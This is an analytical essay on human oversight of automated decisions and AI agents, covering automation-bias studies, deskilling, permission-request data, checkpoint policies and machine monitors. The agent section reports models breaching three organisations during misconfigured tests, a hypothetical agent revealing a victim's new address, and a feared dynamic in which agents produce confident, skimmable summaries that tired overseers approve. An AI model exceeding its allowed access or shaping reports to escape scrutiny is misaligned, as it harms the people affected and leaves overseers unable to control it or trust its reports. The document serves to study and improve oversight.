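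Opacity lowers sensitivity by hiding one kind of evidence, the system's reasons. If nothing else in the file indicates whether the score is right, the reviewer cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, so *d′* is zero and *h* equals *f*. Review can then reduce errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time. A caseworker who overrode 5 per cent of the 10,000 outputs at random would correct 25 errors and introduce 475, leaving 950 errors in total. The sensible policy would be never to override, but then the review would correct no errors.

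Other evidence can make up for the missing reasons. If tenancy and income records raised *d′* from 1.63 to 3, an overseer with the best cut-off would catch about 70 per cent of the wrong outputs and leave about 213 errors in total. An overseer can't use those records to check a prediction about next year, so the office should not expect much from reviewing such scores file by file. A faithful explanation of the score might help, but a merely plausible one could make wrong outputs look right and reduce the overseer's sensitivity further.

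The order in which the caseworker sees the evidence and the score also matters. Sterz and colleagues warn that a high risk score works as an anchor, making people notice whatever in the file agrees with it. The score may therefore influence how the caseworker reads even evidence that is independent of the system. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing the output only after the overseer has reached an independent view. Research they cite found that making people think about a case for themselves first seems to partly reduce the effect, although people then accept the system less readily. In the benefits office, the caseworker could record a provisional decision from the tenancy and income papers before seeing the score of 0.81. This takes longer, but any disagreement between the decision and the score is then a reason to look again.

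### What a second reviewer adds

Appointing a second overseer helps less when both read the same file, because neither can find an error that leaves no trace in it. Suppose that half of the wrong outputs leave a trace in the file, and that each caseworker independently spots 80 per cent of those traces. One caseworker catches 40 per cent of all the errors, two catch 48 per cent, and no number of caseworkers can catch more than 50 per cent. If each caseworker instead had an independent 40 per cent chance of catching any error, two would catch 64 per cent (1 − 0.6²).

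The rule for combining the two opinions also matters. If either caseworker can override an output, either can also overturn a correct one, so *f* rises from 3 per cent to 5.9 per cent if their mistakes are independent. In the 10,000-output example, the second caseworker corrects 40 more errors but introduces about 276 new ones, which is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least seven times as bad as a wrongful override.

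If both caseworkers must agree before overriding, they catch 32 per cent of the errors and almost never make the same slip, so the total falls to about 349. But this gain depends on the wrongful overrides being slips. If a misleading document in the file caused them, both caseworkers would probably make the same mistake.

The AI Act requires a second reviewer in one situation, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a watchlist. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Either reviewer can therefore block a match, which makes sense if stopping an innocent person is much worse than missing a true match. The DIN draft has a clause on keeping these reviewers independent. Putting them in separate rooms would stop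 one from copying the other, but both could still make the same mistake if the photograph is blurred.

The same difficulty arises if the second reviewer is software. In Bauer's model, the chance of establishing a failure falls as the checking system and the system under review rely more on the same underlying AI model and share more errors. If the chance is 80 per cent with unrelated systems, it drops to 40 per cent when both use the same AI model and half of its errors are common to both. The benefits office should therefore ask which AI model a checking tool uses before counting its agreement as a second opinion.

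A second reviewer adds most when given different evidence from the first. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and change the system, the task or the organisation. An analyst who studies a year of the office's decisions can ask for changes that spare later applicants the same errors. To help this applicant before the letter goes out, the second reviewer would need information missing from the first caseworker's file, which a telephone call to her landlord might provide.

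## Evidence on how people oversee automated outputs

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes over the routine part of a job, leaves people the rare and difficult part, and removes the practice they would need to do it well. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, and much of the later research on human oversight tests some part of her argument.

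Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which usually means monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Someone who once ran a plant by hand but has only monitored it for years may be a beginner again, and will have to step in when something has already gone wrong and the work is harder than usual. Bainbridge also reports a worry that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had gained as manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

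In the vigilance experiments Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people could watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when little happened on it. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that companies often install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", because the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

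Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on earlier studies, mostly of process control, and has no experiment of its own. A caseworker in the benefits office has one advantage over a plant operator, which is time to check a housing file. But a caseworker hired after the scoring system arrived may never have assessed a claim from start to finish. Bainbridge's argument implies that this caseworker will be the least able to tell when the system is wrong.

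### Following a system into error

*Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition of automation bias, which covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not detect it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation, as the caseworker did when refusing the housing claim.

Bauer cites a medical study to show that Article 14 of the AI Act cannot prevent automation bias by asking overseers to remain aware of it. In that randomised crossover study, by Wang and colleagues (2023), automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors clinicians made with AI help. The figure is correct but gives a poor idea of the study as a whole.

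Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals checked MRI scans of 200 knees for a torn ligament, using each patient's history and examination results. Each clinician diagnosed every knee once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without it, in random order and 14 days apart, which produced 8,000 pairs of diagnoses. The researchers counted an error as automation bias if a clinician was right alone but wrong after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. Automation bias accounted for 132 of the 290 errors made with AI help. In another 833 cases, AI help corrected a diagnosis that the clinician had got wrong alone.

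The published breakdown of outcomes also shows how often the AI itself was wrong.

| Who made the diagnosis | Share wrong |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 12.8% |
| AI alone | about 9.1% |
| Clinicians with AI | 3.6% |

The clinicians and the AI together did much better than either did alone. The clinicians caught about two-thirds of the AI's wrong diagnoses and overturned less than 1 per cent of its right ones, which easily passes the break-even test for review. The AI still did some harm, because in the cases it got wrong, clinicians were right about 77 per cent of the time without it and 67 per cent with it. Part of that gap may be chance, since people sometimes change their minds between two readings of the same scan. The study was also run on a website, where clinicians took an average of 9 seconds per scan with the AI and 14 without it.

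The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. Before the test, the researchers had shown participants examples of the AI's mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The rate fell from 81 to 25 per cent among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. These numbers don't predict error rates in practice,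 because the researchers invented the suggestions and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. The experiment does show that even experts will follow bad advice from a source that has just been right ten times in a row.

Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent without the AI. Very experienced readers rated it as normal 63 per cent of the time both with and without the AI. Each group made only 30 such readings per condition, so the lack of effect among experts could be due to chance. If experience does protect reviewers, Bainbridge's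 worry about the next generation becomes more serious.

Similar problems occur in offices. *Check the box!* measured how thoroughly people verified an AI system's recommendations when selecting job applicants. Some participants were warned about system errors, some were reminded that they were responsible for the decision, and others received only general information. The experiment also varied how much the screen condensed the applicants' data. People who verified more made better decisions, and both the instructions and the presentation of the data appeared to matter. The correlation is limited evidence that checking improves decisions, because careful people may both check more and choose better.

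### People and AI against the better of the two

The knee study is a favourable case. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare results measured on different scales, the analysis uses Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

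People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second result varied a good deal with the task and with whether people or AI were stronger.

| Experiments | Combination against the better of human or AI alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
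| Creation tasks, with open-ended output | +0.19 (not statistically different from zero) |
| AI stronger than the human | −0.54 |
| Human stronger than the AI | +0.46 |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. When classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

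The right comparison depends on what is claimed for human review. A benefits office that would never let software decide alone can reasonably compare caseworkers who use the software with caseworkers who don't, and the evidence from that comparison is encouraging. If the office also claims that caseworkers correct the software, it must show that the two together do better than the software alone. In decision tasks where AI outperformed people, the combination did worse on average than the AI alone.

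The result has held up fairly well, with some qualifications. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who also wrote the 2024 analysis, published a new one in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). It covers experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results from 420 papers. Compared with the better of people alone or AI alone, the combination scored −0.35, but only 171 results allowed that comparison.

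AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage, so the study is not an independent replication in the usual sense. It also excluded simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about a system like the one that scored the housing applicant.

Some human-AI teams do better than the average. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a conventional stock-planning program recommended an order, a language model revised it, and a person made the final decision. Averaged over three simulated cases, the results were about 10 per cent better than those of the stronger of two alternatives, which paired the program with only the person or only the language model. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) credits Hemmer and colleagues with identifying two sources of such gains, differences in information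 and differences in ability between the person and the AI. The knee clinicians had a patient history, which may have given them information the AI lacked. A caseworker who sees the same 300 items as the scoring system has no such advantage unless someone gathers more information, for example by telephoning the landlord.

How people and AI divide the work may matter most, but there is little evidence yet. In the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the combinations, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results where there was some division of labour, although this finding is exploratory.

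### Reviewing discriminatory recommendations

The AI Act also relies on overseers to protect people from discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether they can. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. "Generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. "Fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered their accuracy from about 92 to 85 per cent.

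Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some with the fair AI's recommendations and some with the generic AI's. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, professionals discriminated against women and Italian applicants. They were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

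Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their results as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by following the AI. But a weak influence on each decision can still produce discrimination. Suppose reviewers choose between an equally qualified man and woman 1,000 times, and would pick the man 480 times on their own. If a biased system switches 70 of their choices from the woman to the man, men win 550 times, even though every reviewer ignores the system most of the time.

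The paper also concludes that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Its results only partly support this, because those preferences biased their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

The experiment in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) rewarded participants for picking high performers, not for being fair, and no real applicant could sue them. Interviews with 13 professionals who volunteered suggest that real workplaces may have the same problem, since the interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. The paper recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring the outcomes of assisted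 decisions. These recommendations are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them.

A biased system can influence decisions that people later make without it. In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), participants made 60 simulated hiring decisions, first alone, then with an AI biased towards one gender, and finally alone again. They followed the AI 70 per cent of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified, and only 8 of 294 noticed the bias. In the last phase, participants who had received no explanations still favoured the gender the AI had favoured. Those who had received counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the AI's recommendation, favoured the other gender.

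### When explanations improve a review

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help reviewers, in experiments where people and the AI were about equally accurate. People did better with the AI's help, but explanations added no reliable improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

Biased AI predictions also misled hospital clinicians. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a survey by Jabbour and colleagues of several hundred clinicians in 13 US states, conducted between April 2022 and January 2023. Each clinician received nine short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73 per cent. Adding explanations that highlighted parts of the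 X-ray reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but the physician Suman Pal pointed out in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* that this improvement was not statistically significant.

The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 one found that people using AI outperformed people working alone by a wider margin when the AI gave explanations. However, if an AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept its advice more often will improve their average results, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. The 2026 result is therefore compatible with Bansal's, and it gives the benefits office no reason to think that explanations would help caseworkers catch wrongful refusals.

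Explanations are most useful when they make an AI's output easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, how hard the explanation was to follow, and the reward for a correct answer. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made verifying the AI's answer substantially easier than solving the maze unaided. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money. On this account, accepting an output without checking it can be a reasonable response to the effort that checking takes.

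Suppose that one in twenty recommendations is wrong and that a full check of a file takes an hour. A caseworker then takes 20 hours on average to find one error. If the errors come from wrong tenancy dates, and the system shows the date it used and the page where it found it, a check might take three minutes and finding an error would take one hour. A list showing that income contributed 30 points and postcode 20 saves no time, because the caseworker has no document to compare it with.

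General information about how a system works also doesn't help a reviewer check a particular output. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people received an explanation of how an algorithm worked and used it over several rounds, but did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

### Skills after the AI is switched off

Recent evidence for Bainbridge's claim about skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps at the end of 2021. Afterwards, doctors performed some procedures with the AI and others without it. The researchers compared only procedures done without AI, in the three months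 before it was introduced and the three months after.

Before the AI was introduced, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures. After its introduction, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 procedures they performed without it. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. All the doctors were highly experienced, so poor training does not explain the result.

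The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, because the study was observational, the patients in the two periods were different, and other conditions at the centres could have changed. It also can't separate lost skill from lost effort. A doctor used to the AI marking polyps on the screen may search less carefully when it is off, which would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The result also doesn't mean that patients were worse off overall, since other procedures used the AI.

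The cause matters less than the result, however, to an organisation that counts on people as a backup. The director who suspends the scoring system assumes that caseworkers will assess claims as well as they did before the office bought it. If they now catch a fifth fewer errors, the fallback plan will work less well than expected, and nobody will know until the office needs it. Having caseworkers assess a random sample of files by hand would at least reveal the decline.

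### Green's case against requiring oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and used the earlier part of this evidence to criticize oversight requirements.

Green's first premise is that people cannot perform the oversight these policies ask of them. They follow wrong advice, override good advice, and introduce their own biases. The experiments with mammograms and job applicants support him. But the premise is too strong if it means people can never do it, because the knee clinicians caught most of the AI's mistakes. In 2020 De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found similar evidence in real work at an American child-welfare hotline, where a technical fault had made some families' risk scores wrong. The staff, who had other information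 about each case, were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one.

Green needs only the weaker premise that nobody may assume oversight works in a given setting without evidence from that setting. The research strongly supports this premise. The share of wrong outputs that reviewers caught ranged from 67 per cent in the knee study to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers of mammograms, and the benefits office could not predict from either figure what share its caseworkers would catch.

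Green argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. A promise of human review makes a controversial algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer. Agencies do have an incentive to include human review, because meaningful review can exempt a decision from the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions. It is much harder to show that an agency would have rejected a system if it had been unable to promise human review. Some agencies might have used the same system with nobody checking it, which would be worse for the housing applicant.

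Green concludes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. Under this proposal, the public could then review and reject the agency's justification. This goes well beyond Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that oversight be possible. The Parliament Magazine published a similar call for the Act to require tests of human oversight.

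The proposal seems right for decisions like housing support, but such a test is a substantial piece of work. Suppose that the office expects its caseworkers to catch about 40 per cent of wrong recommendations and wants to know the figure to within 5 percentage points. With 95 per cent confidence, the number of files with a wrong recommendation that it needs is

1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05² ≈ 369.

If one in twenty files contains an error, the office would have to review about 7,400 files to come across that many. If it reviewed only files that the system recommends refusing, where one in three recommendations is wrong, it would need about 1,100. Both numbers would be higher if a few caseworkers made most of the mistakes. The office could save time by putting more errors in the test, but caseworkers who keep finding errors may look harder than they normally would. Somebody also has to establish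 the right answer for every file, which is impossible if the score predicts what an applicant will do next year.

When agencies justify the algorithm itself, as Green demands, they should compare it with the existing process rather than with perfection. Caseworkers made mistakes before the software arrived, and a test that left out those mistakes could block a system that would have left fewer families without support.

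### Laux's alternative: plan for fallible overseers

Johann Laux accepts much of the same evidence but wants to keep human overseers and design institutions that allow for their weaknesses. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) models these institutions on democracy, which limits the damage officials can do in case they are unwise or dishonest. Laux's principles include requiring overseers to justify what they do, limiting their terms, having groups rather than individuals decide, and making oversight transparent and open to challenge in court.

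Laux also separates two roles that policies tend to merge. Some overseers take part in making a decision, so that nothing happens without them, while others correct decisions already made. In the benefits office, the caseworker has the first role and an appeals officer the second. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. The caseworker needs time and independent evidence before the letter goes out. The appeals officer needs to receive appeals, which won't happen if refused applicants don't know what to dispute.

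In the office, Laux's principles might mean that the manager who bought the system can't also judge whether its oversight works, that caseworkers rotate out of reviewing after a fixed period, and that the office publishes how often caseworkers override the system. These measures address motives and conflicts of interest, which training can't fix. But the principles come from democratic theory, and Laux did not test them on people reviewing AI outputs.

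Laux's and Green's proposals are partly compatible. An agency that had to meet Green's burden of proof would need an oversight arrangement to test, and Laux describes how to build one. They differ on whether the agency may start using the system before the evidence exists, which Green would not allow.

### Remedies and where people have tried them

Recommendations for improving human review are far more common than tests of them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* surveyed reviews of the field and found that they generally presented remedies as advice or design principles, without evaluating how well the remedies worked.

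Warning people about errors is easy but not enough on its own. The knee clinicians and the recruiters had both received warnings and still followed bad advice. Neither experiment included an unwarned group, so the warnings may have helped somewhat. Bainbridge doubted the value of classroom instruction without practice, because people don't remember knowledge they never use. She recommended letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The colonoscopy results suggest this advice is sensible, although they don't show how much practice is enough.

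Making people judge a case before they see the output has better experimental support. In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other designs that force people to think first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An office that chooses software by asking staff which screen they prefer could therefore choose the least effective design.

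Another option is to hide the outputs that are most likely to mislead. The knee study estimated that withholding the AI's diagnosis in its uncertain range would reduce automation bias by 41.7 per cent, but this estimate came from recombining existing answers, not from running the test again. A simulation in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* suggests that withholding poor predictions helps when the human is stronger than the AI, but that showing every prediction is better when the AI is stronger.

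Hospitals have tested changes to workload in real use, with good results. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 on a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial of more than 100,000 women, in which an AI system sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of them and two read the high-risk ones, whereas two radiologists read every mammogram in the comparison group. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the comparison group, and AI support reduced the number of readings by about 44 per cent. The trial shows that deciding in advance where people should look can work outside a laboratory, but because it tested the whole arrangement, it can't show how much of the gain came from giving radiologists more time for difficult images.

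Adding a reviewer without removing other work can worsen performance. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. A caseworker who must assess a claim independently, read the score and explain any difference needs more time per file. If the office keeps its old targets, the independent assessment will probably become a formality.

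Outside the laboratory, airport security has long used seeded errors. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and tells the screener immediately afterwards whether the object was real. This keeps screeners alert and lets supervisors measure how much they miss. Bainbridge warned against the related practice of artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer. The airport method largely avoids that problem because the screener learns at once that the image was a test.

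The benefits office could do the same with invented files, provided the software removes them before any letter goes out. It should be careful about judging individuals by the results. A caseworker who catches 4 of 10 planted errors has a true detection rate between 12 and 74 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, so ten files are too few to distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. Twenty caseworkers with 20 planted files each would give the office 400 results, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 5 percentage points, or slightly less precisely if the caseworkers differ much.

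## Supervising AI agents that act faster than people can check

A caseworker who reviews a score has one recommendation to judge, and nothing happens to the applicant until the letter goes out. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a sequence of actions with tools, such as searching files, running code or sending messages, so a caseworker supervising one has many actions to judge, and some can affect the applicant before the letter goes out. Suppose the benefits office replaces its scoring system with an agent that handles housing claims from start to finish. The agent requests records, writes to landlords, updates files and schedules payments, taking about 40 actions per claim.

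One applicant has left a violent partner. The agent writes to her old address to confirm her previous tenancy, and the letter mentions her new address. The agent then correctly approves her claim. A caseworker who checks only the decision will find no error. Reading the whole log would reveal the letter, but only after it had been sent, and reading every log would use up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

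Small error rates add up over long sequences. If each action had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong, about 18 per cent of claims would contain at least one wrong action. Agents also work across many systems at once, so one small mistake can cascade (Passi and Singh, 2026). *The Oversight Fallacy*, their paper drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes three oversight practices: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it. An audit would have come too late to stop the letter.

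### How many people it would take

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which reports figures the company released in September. Assume that each agent takes one consequential action an hour and that a person needs one minute to check it. Both numbers are assumptions, not Anthropic's. Every hour then brings

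30,000 × 1 minute = 30,000 minutes, or 500 hours, of checking,

so 500 people would have to check without pause. At 1,600 working hours a year each, covering nights and weekends would take about 2,700 full-time staff.

One action an hour is a low estimate if most decisions matter. Anthropic counted more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 an hour, and reviewing each decision for one minute would keep about 22,400 people busy around the clock. A minute is a short time to work out whether a deletion will damage someone else's project.

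Sampling needs far fewer people. Five people could check 1 per cent of the consequential actions in the first calculation, which would be enough to estimate how often agents go wrong and to correct the system. But 99 per cent of the harmful actions would still go ahead unchecked.

### The case that agents wear down their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that hiring more people would not be enough, because companies design agents in ways that hinder oversight and erode the skills people need for it. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Samir Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

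The argument begins with the user of an agent, who is usually also its overseer. A programmer wants a task finished, but the agent keeps stopping to ask permission. After enough harmless requests, the programmer stops reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. To judge a request properly, the programmer would need to know the agent's plan, what it has already done and what else the action could affect. Instead, the screen shows a long, fast stream of the agent's processing, and the agent's stated reasons may omit what drove the action.

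Mitchell and colleagues then apply Bainbridge's point that people lose skills they no longer practise, and describe a feedback loop. Developers often train language models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of what they do. If a tired user approves anything that sounds confident, and each approval counts as a success in training, the model may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which give the next user even less reason to look closely.

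The paper sums this up as "oversight degrades the overseer", which is stronger than its evidence. Much of that evidence concerns people who handed a task to an AI system, such as writing an essay with a language model, rather than people who only supervised one. The distinction hardly matters for a programmer who does both, but it matters for the benefits office, which could have some caseworkers assess claims by hand while others supervise the agent. The training loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a potential risk and reports no measured case.

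It proposes that developers slow users down at important moments, for instance by having them record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or asking them what evidence would change their mind. It also proposes that developers interrupt users less, by leaving checks that need no judgement to software and presenting related actions as one batch. Deployers would schedule breaks and rotations, have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI, drop output targets that reward quick approval, and make sure that whoever approves an action doesn't benefit from it.

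Some of the proposals measure the overseer. Software could track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or plant known errors and send users on a break if they miss one. The paper also proposes a new test of whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people aim for it. For example, a user who knows the software times each review can wait 30 seconds before clicking.

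Breaks, rotation and planted errors have the advantage of not relying on tired people to notice that they are tired. However, the paper gathers these measures from earlier research and doesn't test them on people supervising agents.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the plan is already under way. An Anthropic study described by Resilient Cyber does offer a little evidence of adaptation. New users interrupted the agent in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Experienced users may have learned when to step in, but the percentages don't show whether they stopped the right actions.

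### What permission requests catch

For a long time, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most requests are harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. This suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual requests, although people also reject safe plans that are not what they wanted.

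An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6 per cent of the time. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published counts imply this breakdown:

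| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, less than one percentage point more than the automated check alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the check missed, about 5 per cent. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, so the commands it missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise.

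The testers also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. That fits the account of approval fatigue, but the testers had no code of their own at stake, and people protecting a real project might be more careful. Anthropic also designed the study and benefits when customers let its agent run for longer.

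Many users had stopped approving each step. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had set up a rule that approved some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company that promises human approval of every action should find out how many of its users have turned approval off.

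### Fewer approvals, and limits set in advance

Singapore's approach is to ask for human approval less often. On 22 January 2026, its Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced guidance for organisations that deploy agents (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). According to Fintech News Singapore, the guidance recommends checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially an irreversible one such as a payment, and advance limits on an agent's autonomy and the services it can reach.

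Checkpoints would greatly reduce the review work in the benefits office. With 20,000 claims a year and 40 actions per claim, spending a minute approving each action would take about 13,300 hours, the work of eight full-time caseworkers. If only two actions per claim were irreversible and needed approval, caseworkers could spend five minutes on each and need about 3,300 hours, or two full-time jobs. Each caseworker would still approve about 12 actions an hour, nearly all of them harmless, and would pass 50 in about four hours. Checkpoints therefore give caseworkers more time for each decision but don't remove the monotony.

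They also depend on somebody recognising in advance which actions are irreversible. A payment is an obvious candidate, but a routine letter to a former address may not be. Opening a confidential file leaves the file unchanged, but a person or company that learns its contents can't be made to unlearn them.

Users can also reduce interruptions by approving a whole plan before work starts, an option Anthropic offers in Claude Code. This lets them judge the planned work as a whole, but the agent's later actions may depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

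Limits set in advance don't depend on anybody's attention. If the office's agent cannot send letters in cases marked for domestic violence, the limit applies equally to the first claim and the ten-thousandth. It fails if the case lacks the mark or the software doesn't enforce the limit. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that, in response, Anthropic now requires organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default, verify the isolation before every test, and monitor continuously. The verification is important because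 a written limit is only a procedural guarantee until someone tests whether it holds.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would set the outermost limit on an agent's autonomy earlier, when developers decide what to build. They argue that the risk to people grows as people give up more control. In the benefits office, this would favour an agent that can gather documents and draft letters but cannot send them, even if an agent that could send them had passed its tests.

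### Machine monitors

Software can check AI agents as fast as they act. At Anthropic, a monitor examines every action by the company's internal agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 in total. Reviewing all of those at a minute each would take a person about 355 hours, which is less than three people work full-time in a month. A second system searches for problems that develop more gradually. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which selects about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, for people to read.

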